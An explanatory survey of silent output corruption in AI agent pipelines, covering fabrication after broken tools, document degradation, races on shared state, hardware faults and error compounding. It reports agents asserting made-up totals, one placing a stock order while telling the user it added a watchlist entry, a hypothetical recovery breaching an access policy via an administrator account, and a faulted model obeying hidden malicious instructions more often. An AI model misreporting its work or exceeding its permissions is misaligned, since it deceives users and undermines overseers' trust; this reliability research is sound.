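# Silent output corruption in multi-step AI agent pipelines: how it spreads, how it is detected, and whether recovery keeps outputs trustworthy

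## What is silent corruption, and what would it mean for a recovery to be trustworthy?

Silent corruption is a wrong output or stored state that no component of a computer system reports. An AI agent pipeline splits a task into steps, which language models, tools and ordinary code carry out in order. Pipelines are prone to silent corruption because they can run to the last step without returning an error message and still deliver a false document. A tool is any outside program that a model can call, such as a database, a calculator or a web service. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, software executes it, and the result is added to the model's input as text.

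Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code sets the order of model and tool calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A pipeline can combine the two by fixing the order of steps but giving the model some freedom within each step. Each step is called a stage, and passing one stage's output to the next is called a handoff. The orchestrator is the software that determines which stage or tool runs next and what happens after a failure. Some pipelines also contain a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an output before the pipeline uses it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a design in which a verifier's rejection counts as a failure signal, so the orchestrator can respond to it as it would to a timeout.

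*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a case of silent corruption from an experiment with deliberately broken tools. An agent had to add up the revenue in a sales table, but the tool returned only half of the rows and no error message. The agent summed those rows and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. Suppose a second stage then used that figure in the monthly sales report, and a third stage mailed the report to the managers. The orchestrator's log would show three successes even though the report contained the wrong total.

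The arithmetic is correct. Kaynar and colleagues point out that an answer computed from truncated rows is grounded in the rows the agent received, so it passes a check that looks for the figure's support in the tool output. Only a comparison with the ground truth, the known correct answer used to grade outputs in an experiment, reveals the $16,750 gap.

If the database had refused access, the agent could have replied that the data were unavailable. That would be a loud failure, meaning that some component reports the problem, either with an error message or by admitting that data are missing. The experimenters graded every run as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, which is a specific wrong or unsupported answer asserted as fact. The $32,000 is a fabrication by this definition, although the agent invented nothing. Silent corruption is a wider term that also covers damage without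 any assertion, as would happen if the agent saved its half table over the complete one.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for such chains long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

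Suppose the table lost its rows because the database connection had a cap on the size of replies. The cap is a fault that stays dormant while tables are small and becomes active with the first table that exceeds it. The incomplete table in the tool's memory is an error, and the tool fails when it delivers that table to the agent. For the agent, this failure is an external fault. It puts an error into the agent's working text, where the missing rows lead to a wrong total. The agent fails in turn when it passes that total to the report-writing stage. The same $32,000 is therefore a failure of the agent and an external fault for the report-writing stage, so anyone who asks where the fault lay has to say which system they mean.

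Many errors never get that far. If the report needed only the name of one product, and that name was in the rows that arrived, the missing half would do no harm. Avižienis and colleagues write that an error may go no further because redundancy in the system absorbs it, or because later processing overwrites the erroneous part or never uses it.

A failure is signalled when a mechanism checks the delivered service, detects the loss and sends a warning. Otherwise it is unsignalled. The checking mechanism can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss. Similarly, the taxonomy calls an error detected if a message indicates its presence and latent if not. In the sales example, the database tool fails without a signal, and the error stays latent through the sum, the report and the mailing.

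The word "silent" has changed its meaning since 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues used "silent failure" for a failure in which a system delivers no service. A fail-silent system, which goes quiet when it fails, is useful because it sends no false data to its neighbours. Current writing on agents uses "silent" for nearly the opposite case, in which a faulty output arrives without a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), for instance, uses "silent API failure" for a well-formed reply from a web service that carries status 200, the code for success, but does not answer the agent's request.

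Language models can also cause an error signal to be lost after a component has sent it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of incidents in a long-running agent system, calls a failure "fail-plausible" when the model turns an error into fluent, believable content for the user. For example, if the database reported a connection timeout and the next stage wrote that sales were flat this month, the signal would be lost at the second handoff. A failure can therefore be silent for the person who reads the report even when the logs contain a warning.

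### Measuring silent failure

Suresh Babu and Agrawal define the silent failure rate as follows:

silent failure rate = incorrect outputs returned without detection ÷ all completed outputs

The denominator leaves out runs that stopped with an error, because a silent failure by definition looks successful from outside. Task success rate is the share of all tasks that are completed correctly. Completion rate is the share of runs that deliver any output.

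Ten invented runs of the sales pipeline show how the three measures can differ. In runs 1 to 6 the full table arrives. In run 7 the table arrives truncated and without an error message. In runs 8 to 10 the database returns an error. One orchestrator stops whenever it receives an error message. A second never stops. After an error it uses a saved copy of the table, which is current in run 8 but out of date in runs 9 and 10. A third stops at error messages and also withholds the report unless the row count matches an expected count. This check catches the truncated table in run 7, but it also rejects a good report in run 6 because the expected count is wrong.

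| Orchestrator's rule | Correct | Silently wrong | Stopped and reported | Completion | Task success | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at error messages | 6 | 1 | 3 | 70% | 60% | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Use the saved copy | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Also check the row count | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% (0 of 5) |

A team that looked only at task success and completion would pick the saved copy, and its managers would receive three false reports instead of one. The row count removes the false reports but also removes a correct one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false report is compared with a missing one, which the three rates don't measure.

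*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* describes a guard program that withholds suspect values. With faults in a quarter of cases, the guarded agents answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 24.6% wrong without a guard. The guard made the delivered answers far more reliable, but if the unguarded agents answered everything, it also lowered the share of all tasks answered correctly from roughly 75% to roughly 65%.

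*ArrivalBench* (2026), which tests data-processing programs that agents write, includes a case where silent failures mostly became crashes. A paragraph in the prompt warning of hazards cut Claude Sonnet 5's silent failure rate from 48.2% to 10.5%. The crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0% because the model began adding rules to its database tables that incoming data violated. The combined failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%, which understates the benefit to someone who has to act on the outputs, since far fewer of them were silently wrong.

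A silent failure rate can also be low because of the faults the experimenters chose. Suresh Babu and Agrawal ran a fixed workflow with no recovery against faults that produced detectable problems, such as timeouts and malformed replies. It succeeded on 70.1% of tasks and had no silent failures. When the tools instead returned wrong but plausible values, the same workflow succeeded on 84.8% of tasks and failed silently on 15.2%. The second experiment injected faults at lower rates, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Still, the absence of silent failures in the first experiment is little evidence that the workflow can catch a wrong value.

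Definitions of silent failure also differ. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer-aided design software, counts a silent failure only if the agent explicitly claims to be done, the resulting solid is valid, and at least one check of its properties fails. It then divides the number of silent failures by the number of all attempts. Calculated this way, the first orchestrator's single false report gives a rate of 10%, compared with 14% under the formula above. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing silent failure rates from two experiments.

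### Four conditions for a trustworthy recovery

The original definition of dependability in Avižienis and colleagues is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. A recovery can produce the right number and still fall short of that, because an error may have had effects before anyone found it. Four conditions cover what a person who relies on the pipeline needs:

1. The result is correct, or the pipeline honestly reports that there is none.
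2. The damage that the error caused is undone, and the repair has caused no new damage.
3. The recovery has kept to the rules that bind the pipeline, such as limits on access and requirements of consent.
4. The user has learned of the error.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how agents deal with earlier errors, suggests this division by grading correction, protected data, policy compliance and disclosure separately. Its "complete recovery" is stricter about the result because the original task must also succeed, so an honest report that no result is available does not qualify. A pipeline whose data source is gone cannot meet that standard, and the best outcome available is a clear statement that no total exists.

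Suppose the $32,000 report went out on Monday, and an automatic purchasing stage used it to cut next month's stock order. On Tuesday a row-count check finds that rows were missing. The orchestrator repeats the query through an administrator account that company policy reserves for staff, receives all the rows, and replaces the old report with one that gives $48,750. The new report is correct, but the stock order is still too small, the query broke the access policy, and the managers have not been told that Monday's figure was wrong. A grader that compared only the final report with the ground truth would record a full success. A pipeline that restored the stock order within its permissions, withdrew Monday's figure and told the managers that it had no reliable total would satisfy all four conditions without producing the correct total.

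Undoing the damage is sometimes impossible. In a run that Dokme and colleagues recorded, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent, which had no watchlist function at that point, placed an order for one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but cannot remove it from the record, so no later action can restore the original state exactly. Cancelling the order and telling the user would still be very useful, and would fully meet the disclosure condition. Dokme and colleagues accept disclosure before or after the repair and do not require the agent to ask first, reasoning that the repair restores the user's own state and that asking takes an extra turn. But where a policy requires consent for a change, they do not count consent given afterwards.

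### Three kinds of recovery

Self-correction is an agent's repair of its own earlier error, with or without outside information. In the sales example, the agent might compare the number of rows it summed with a separate count, find that half are missing, and withdraw its total. A retry runs the same component again after a failure. This helps if the cause was temporary, such as another program briefly locking the database, but not if a cap on reply size cuts the table at the same place each time. Substitution replaces the failed component with another that is meant to do the same job, such as a second database or a fallback model. A fallback model is a learned model that takes over when a language model fails, refuses or is unavailable.

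Suresh Babu and Agrawal list six further actions an orchestrator can take, including replanning, handing over to a person and terminating. Their policy chooses among all of these based on an observed failure signal. The truncated table produces no such signal, so without a verifier nothing triggers a retry or substitution, however good the recovery policy is.

When a failure does produce a signal, recovery can hide it, as the saved copy of the table did in runs 9 and 10. A spare component may also share the weakness of the one it replaces. If the second database has the same size cap, both return half the table for the same query, and comparing their totals wouldn't reveal the error because both would be $32,000. This is a common-mode failure, in which two or more components fail on the same input, often for the same reason.

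## Where does silent corruption come from, and how common is it?

Silent corruption can start in a tool, in a model's own work, in the timing of two agents' actions, in the ordinary software around the models, or in the machines that run them. How common it is depends on how often each type of fault occurs and how often that fault ends in a wrong output that no component reports:

frequency of silent corruption = sum over fault types of (rate of the fault × share of its occurrences that end silently wrong)

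Fault-injection experiments measure only the share, because the experimenters cause every fault themselves. Incident reports from running systems are more informative about the rate, but they leave out incidents nobody noticed. No study below measures both across a range of deployed pipelines, so none supports a general figure.

### Tools that return part of the data

The false total of $32,000 came from a test environment called RetryRealistic, in which Kaynar and colleagues gave agents eight tools. Four read, write, list and search for files, and the other four run shell commands, query a database, call a web service and do arithmetic. The files and databases are real, so permission errors come from the operating system, not canned messages. The web service is a local imitation that returns prepared data. The 30 tasks need between two and seven tool calls each.

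In a faulted run, the test software breaks the first tool call that matches a target set for the task. Three of the nine fault types are timeouts, network errors and locked databases, after which a repeated call succeeds half the time. The other six persist however often the agent retries. These are refused permission, missing login, missing file, failed command, malformed output and "partial success", in which the tool returns a plausible but incomplete or degraded result with no error message. Every task has another route to the answer, so an agent that notices the fault can still succeed.

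Four models had 525 faulted runs each, for a total of 2,100. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers against the ground truth.

| Agent's model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

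Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. About half of Haiku's unsuccessful runs were fabrications, compared with a third for Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded far less often. A high success rate therefore gives little assurance that the remaining failures will be easy to notice.

The type of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. Partial success led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs and had the highest fabrication rate of any fault for every agent. When permission was refused, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, still fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-success runs. Kaynar and colleagues calculate that fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation came from other sources, such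 as the particular task or chance.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger of a truncated reply. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-success fault fired, it left the data unchanged, for example because the query returned only one row. In another 17 runs, the agent never made the targeted call. If none of those 101 runs ended in fabrication, the rate among runs with damaged data was about 56%.

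Fabrication was less common when agents retried repeatedly than when they retried once or not at all. On persistent faults, 20.7% of runs ended in fabrication when the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7.0% when it retried three times or more. This doesn't show that retrying itself prevents fabrication, because an agent that keeps retrying has usually noticed the problem. The figures are consistent with what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact and bases its answer on them. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

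A further experiment on 27 tasks varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the point of failure and the persistence of the failure the same. A misleading partial result led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit statement that the data were unavailable in 16.0%. Correct answers rose from 42.0% with the partial result to 60.5% with the explicit statement, because agents without data were more likely to look for another source.

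This effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs where the tool returned partial data and in none where it returned a message that there were no data. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, did so in 37% and 33% of runs respectively, so silent ingestion explains little of its fabrication.

Kaynar and colleagues also removed the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial success. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% and 45.5%), so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out its reasoning seems to give the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Instructing agents to report missing data and never invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help on partial success, where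 the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent cannot report missing rows it has not noticed. Having a second model monitor the agents also helped least on truncated data.

The overall 17.3% reflects the mix of faults in the test, and a real service has its own mix. If 90% of a service's faults were truncated replies and 10% were refused permissions, 36% of its faults would end in fabrication at the rates above. If the proportions were reversed, about 18% would. Neither figure measures how often faults occur, and a service whose tools truncate one reply in 10,000 is at much less risk than one whose database caps every large reply.

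### The model's own edits

A model can also damage a document it was told to edit, even when every tool works correctly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and music notation, and uses real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

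Checking edits in so many fields would normally require expert reference answers. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by expense category. A fresh session of the same model then merges the files back into one ledger in chronological order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage.

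For each domain, a program parses the original and returned documents and compares their content. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score considerably, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. The model also sees 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need for the task.

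All 19 models lost content. The average loss after 20 interactions was about 50%. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished with scores of 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. If every interaction removed the same proportion of what was left, the share preserved each time would be

0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

or a loss of about 1.4% per interaction. That sounds like a steady trickle of small slips, which a user might tolerate or correct along the way.

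Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of all damage to critical failures, which they define as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of runs had no critical failure in 20 interactions. The other 38% accounted for most of its loss, which works out to roughly 43 points per affected run. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a user who checked a few early edits would probably find them nearly perfect and stop checking.

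The damage from weaker models is mainly deleted content, while the damage from the best models is mainly content that is still present but wrong. This matters for detection because counting the entries in a ledger can reveal a deletion but not a changed amount.

The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code finished about six points lower on average than without them, although the test used a basic agent program and a better one might improve the results. Results also varied widely by domain. Python code was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models kept at least 98% of the content, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11. Removing the unneeded documents raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

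The 25% figure therefore applies to demanding edits to medium-sized documents, in domains chosen for variety rather than for how often people work in them. It also covers only models released by March 2026. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so newer models may well lose much less. The figure leaves out errors in the first edit that the inverse edit happens to cancel, although a user who stopped after the first edit would keep them. But it includes any damage the model had warned of, because the score compares only documents.

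### Omissions that the tests do not cover

An output can be wrong because it omits something. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in programs that agents had written or repaired to remove a security weakness. They ran seven agent frameworks (software for organising one or more models into an agent) on 150 Python tasks. After dropping 20 runs without valid output, they had 1,030 traces (run records).

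Bai and colleagues checked each program's syntax and ran functional tests on it. If it passed both, they ran a static analyser, which inspects code without executing it, and scored how easily an attacker could exploit the program. This process identified 252 suspect programs. The researchers read each one and confirmed 170 silent failures, 39 of which contained a genuine but incomplete defence.

Omissions made up 82 of the 170 failures. In a typical case, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the program passed. In 52 other cases the agent introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code, and in 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. The researchers rated 22 of the failures as critical.

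The 170 failures out of 1,030 (16.5%) do not show how often agents write insecure code in general, because all tasks concerned security weaknesses. Bai and colleagues sampled the first 50 tasks in proportion to the types of weakness in a dataset, but for the later 100 they deliberately looked for recurring, ambiguous or rare failure patterns. All seven frameworks also ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The total depends heavily on 26 tasks in which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, as these account for 107 of the 170 failures.

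The number could also be too low for these tasks. The researchers read only programs that the analyser or the score had flagged, so the number excludes weaknesses that both missed. The 1,030 traces also include any programs that openly failed the functional tests. The silent failure rate defined earlier leaves such failures out of the denominator, which can only raise the result. The study does establish that programs can pass their tests and still have a security weakness in many separate cases, including serious ones.

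### Races on shared state

Two agents can corrupt data without either making a mistake. Suppose a stock record shows 100 units. A purchasing agent reads it to add a delivery of 20, and a sales agent reads it to subtract an order of 30. The purchasing agent writes 120, and then the sales agent, which still has 100 in its working text, writes 70. Both writes succeed, but the record is missing the delivery and should show 90.

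This is a lost update, and the sales agent's outdated 100 is a stale read. *S-Bus* (2026) defines such a race as two agents reading the same version of a shared item, both preparing changes, and both saving them as changes to that version, with no new read after the first save. *CoAgent* (2026) attributes the fault to how the agents' reads and writes interleave, which leaves a final state that could not have resulted if the agents had worked one after the other, in any order. In the stock example, either order would have given 90.

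Ordinary programs have the same problem, but language models leave more time for it to occur. A conventional program may read and update a number within milliseconds. An agent may spend minutes producing text between reading a file and changing it, and other agents can change the file in the meantime. *Position* (2026) argues for this reason that many failures of multi-agent systems are problems of concurrency control, the techniques databases use to keep simultaneous changes consistent. It connects these failures to misalignment between agents, a category containing 36.9% of the failures in an earlier taxonomy. Misalignment can have other causes, so we can't infer from that figure how many failures are races.

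Measured rates depend on how the agents are arranged. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a 90% anomaly rate when a planner, an executor and a monitor share a workspace, but states that its six scenarios cannot establish how common such anomalies are in production. In another workload, 3% remained under snapshot isolation, a standard database safeguard, because some read-only operations bypassed its validation and produced outdated results without an error. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, reports corruption rates from 0.46% with two workers sharing a directory to 98.46% with ten workers writing at once. The paper promotes Liu's own countermeasure, which is a reason for caution, but such a wide range is plausible when the result depends on how many agents there are and how often they write.

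A race also doesn't always do harm. If the two agents had edited different paragraphs of a report, a program could have merged their changes and kept both. The definition in *S-Bus* covers only the order of reads and saves, not whether the final text is coherent.

### Software and operations around the model

Wu's study of a personal-assistant system helps show which faults arise on their own, something experiments that inject chosen faults cannot do. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as news digests and backups, on one computer. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something went wrong while all automatic indicators stayed green. The incidents fall into five classes according to how the error escaped notice.

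| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A text-processing program stopped at an invalid character on the production computer and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and worked without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | "Free quota used up" passed through three layers of software and arrived as "502: Bad Gateway" |
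| Fabrication | 4 | Error messages got into a model's input, and the model wrote an analysis of a platform crisis that had not happened |
| Omitted operations and blind diagnostics | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days while the operating system also blocked the diagnostic programs, whose empty output looked normal |

The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Fabrication, the class that Wu considers specific to language models, accounts for 4 of the 22. One of those four came from a fallback script that produced text resembling a review after the model call had failed. Most of the incidents came from ordinary problems with file paths, error handling, permissions and forgotten steps, so a team that looked only for model errors would have missed them.

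The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could have prevented none of them and would have given a partial warning of two. Twelve involved something that no check had covered. After each incident Wu added new checks, and he rates 13 of the 15 (87%) as at least partly blocked from recurring. People reading the delivered messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures.

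The zero is partly a result of how Wu selected the incidents. A problem that an existing check caught early would not have become a silent incident, so it would not be in the collection. The result shows that failures could go undetected for weeks while many checks passed, but it does not mean that the checks were useless.

Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks is about one every two and a half days. This isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how many times the jobs ran. The count also leaves out incidents that were still silent at the end, so the true number may be higher. Wu and an AI collaborator who helped run the system did all the classification, without independent reviewers. Evidence from one system with one operator can show that these five classes occur in practice, but their proportions may be quite different in another company's pipeline.

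### Faults in hardware and model-serving software

Memory faults can corrupt a language model while it is running by flipping bits in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because modern graphics processors correct single-bit errors. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run. The study compared more than 4,300 such runs with more than 2,400 undamaged ones, using three agent benchmarks and three models with 27 to 30 billion weights each.

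Much of the damage was obvious. Some models repeated one token until they reached the output limit, and no agent recovered from this. Others wrote tool calls in an invalid format, and agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of those runs, depending on the model. On a benchmark of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

A few faults produced fluent text and valid actions with the wrong content, such as a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction or a message to the wrong recipient. All of these pass a format check. Rubey and colleagues also took one fault that had made an agent obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data and ran the damaged model on every task of the same benchmark. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while task success went from 56% to 58%, so monitoring task success would not have revealed the problem. The researchers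 picked this fault for its effect, so the result shows that such damage is possible but not how likely it is. They did not measure how common the subtle errors were, and because they caused every fault themselves, the study also can't show how often memory errors occur naturally.

The software that serves a model to users can have similar effects, and at least one count is available from a large live service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes excluded the most probable next token. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault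 until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

The misrouting bug began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how requests were distributed then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

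Even the initial 0.8% matters for a pipeline that makes many calls. If each of 20 calls had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, about 15% of runs would contain at least one such call. In reality the calls were not independent, because a user who had once reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Fewer runs would therefore be affected, but those runs would be affected repeatedly.

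User complaints led to the discovery. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The published shares measure how many requests the misrouting affected, not how many answers were wrong or how many wrong answers people used without noticing.

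## How does an error grow and change as it passes through later steps?

A wrong output from one stage becomes part of the next stage's input. The damage it does depends on how many stages follow and how often they remove inherited errors or add new ones.

### The product rule

The simplest estimate treats every step as a separate gamble. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the others, then

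chance that no step goes wrong = p^n

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly applies Lusser's law, a rule from reliability engineering, to agents that are each right 98% of the time. Three such agents in a row all succeed in 94.1% of runs, five in 90.4% and ten in 81.7%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level s:

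number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 50%, an accuracy of 98% per step allows about 34 steps, 99% allows 69 and 99.9% allows 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% can look negligible in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks that are ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps fail independently, and that the model never corrects an error. Real pipelines break these assumptions, which can make them more reliable than the formula predicts. For example, if ten agents with 98% accuracy all fail on the same 2% of inputs, the pipeline succeeds in 98% of runs instead of the predicted 81.7%, because the errors all occur in the same runs.

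*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster with task duration than it would if errors at different steps were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between those errors. But at a fixed average error rate, positive correlation makes error-free runs more common, as with the ten agents. Reliability would fall faster only if the error rate rose during a run or if longer tasks also had harder steps. Assuming a constant error rate can also misrepresent how damage happens, since a few large failures caused most of the losses in DELEGATE-52, the document-editing benchmark.

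Long chains can succeed if accuracy per step is high enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model works through MD5, a standard checksum, in 196 tool calls that depend on one another. A 50% chance of completing that many calls without an error requires 99.65% accuracy per call. The study made the arithmetic reliable by sampling several answers to each basic operation and comparing them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives each agent only one step and discards any answer that shows signs of trouble before the next agent can use it. An error rate of one in a million per step would still spoil 63% of million-step runs, so a design like this has to catch errors at the step where they occur.

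### Adding repair

Let e be the chance that a step corrupts a sound run, and r the chance that it repairs a corrupted one. If c(n) is the share of runs that are corrupted after n steps, then after one more step the share is

c(n+1) = (1 − r) × c(n) + e × [1 − c(n)]

Starting from no corruption, this gives

c(n) = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^n]

With e = 2% and no repair, 33% of runs are corrupted after 20 steps, the same as under the product rule. With r = 10%, the share is

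0.167 × (1 − 0.88^20) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Repair makes little difference in a short pipeline. After four steps the two shares are 7.8% and 6.7%. After 200 steps they are 98% and 17%, because with repair the corrupted share levels off at e/(e + r), where each step repairs as many runs as it corrupts. Halving e or doubling r lowers that level by the same amount, to 9.1%.

O'Reilly's article includes a similar calculation for checks at handoffs. If each check catches 90% of failures, accuracy per agent rises from 98% to 99.8%, and a ten-agent pipeline succeeds in 98% of runs. This optimistically assumes that every caught failure is repaired. The repair formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one.

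Direct evidence on r is sparse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and its visible symptom appeared after another 67% of the run. In 72% of runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the corrupted state.

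Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those reports was based on the false assumption that Alex Turner had received the question.

These figures suggest that agents often fail to use evidence they already have. They don't give a value for r, because the collection includes only failed runs and so leaves out any that repaired their error and succeeded. The annotations also need some caution because a language model made them. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the origin of the error before the step human labellers had marked as decisive, though the two labels are defined differently.

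Errors can pass to later steps through stored work as well as through beliefs stated in messages. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists intermediate tables, cached database layouts and partial code edits among the things that later steps reuse as if they were correct. The final output can then match everything the agent has stored and still be wrong.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Inherited errors could explain this, because a step that starts from a wrong value usually produces another. The model might also make new mistakes more often as the run goes on.

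Sinha and colleagues separated these possibilities by grading whether each step updated the previous value correctly, even if that value was already wrong. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

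The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the input. It fell further as they raised the share of errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still lost accuracy when the history contained errors.

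A model that sees its own earlier errors becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that correct steps are hard to identify objectively in such tasks.

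Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and presumably they worked from the words and numbers themselves, which were all still in the input. Models without this kind of reasoning did better when a program removed older turns from their input, but removing turns is safe only if no later step needs them. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, until the extra text used up their input limit, but the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself.

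Later work weakens the case that reasoning models are immune. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the input of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, as models tended to repeat the mistake they had seen. Gemini could reason before answering, but only for up to 2,048 tokens. The wrong answer was also for the same question the model had to answer, so the model could copy it, whereas each turn of the running-total test required a new calculation.

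The benefit of reasoning also seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that need step-by-step computation, but less often than ordinary models on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning. *FoE* (2026) finds that a model's own reflection removes only a very small part of the errors in its written reasoning.

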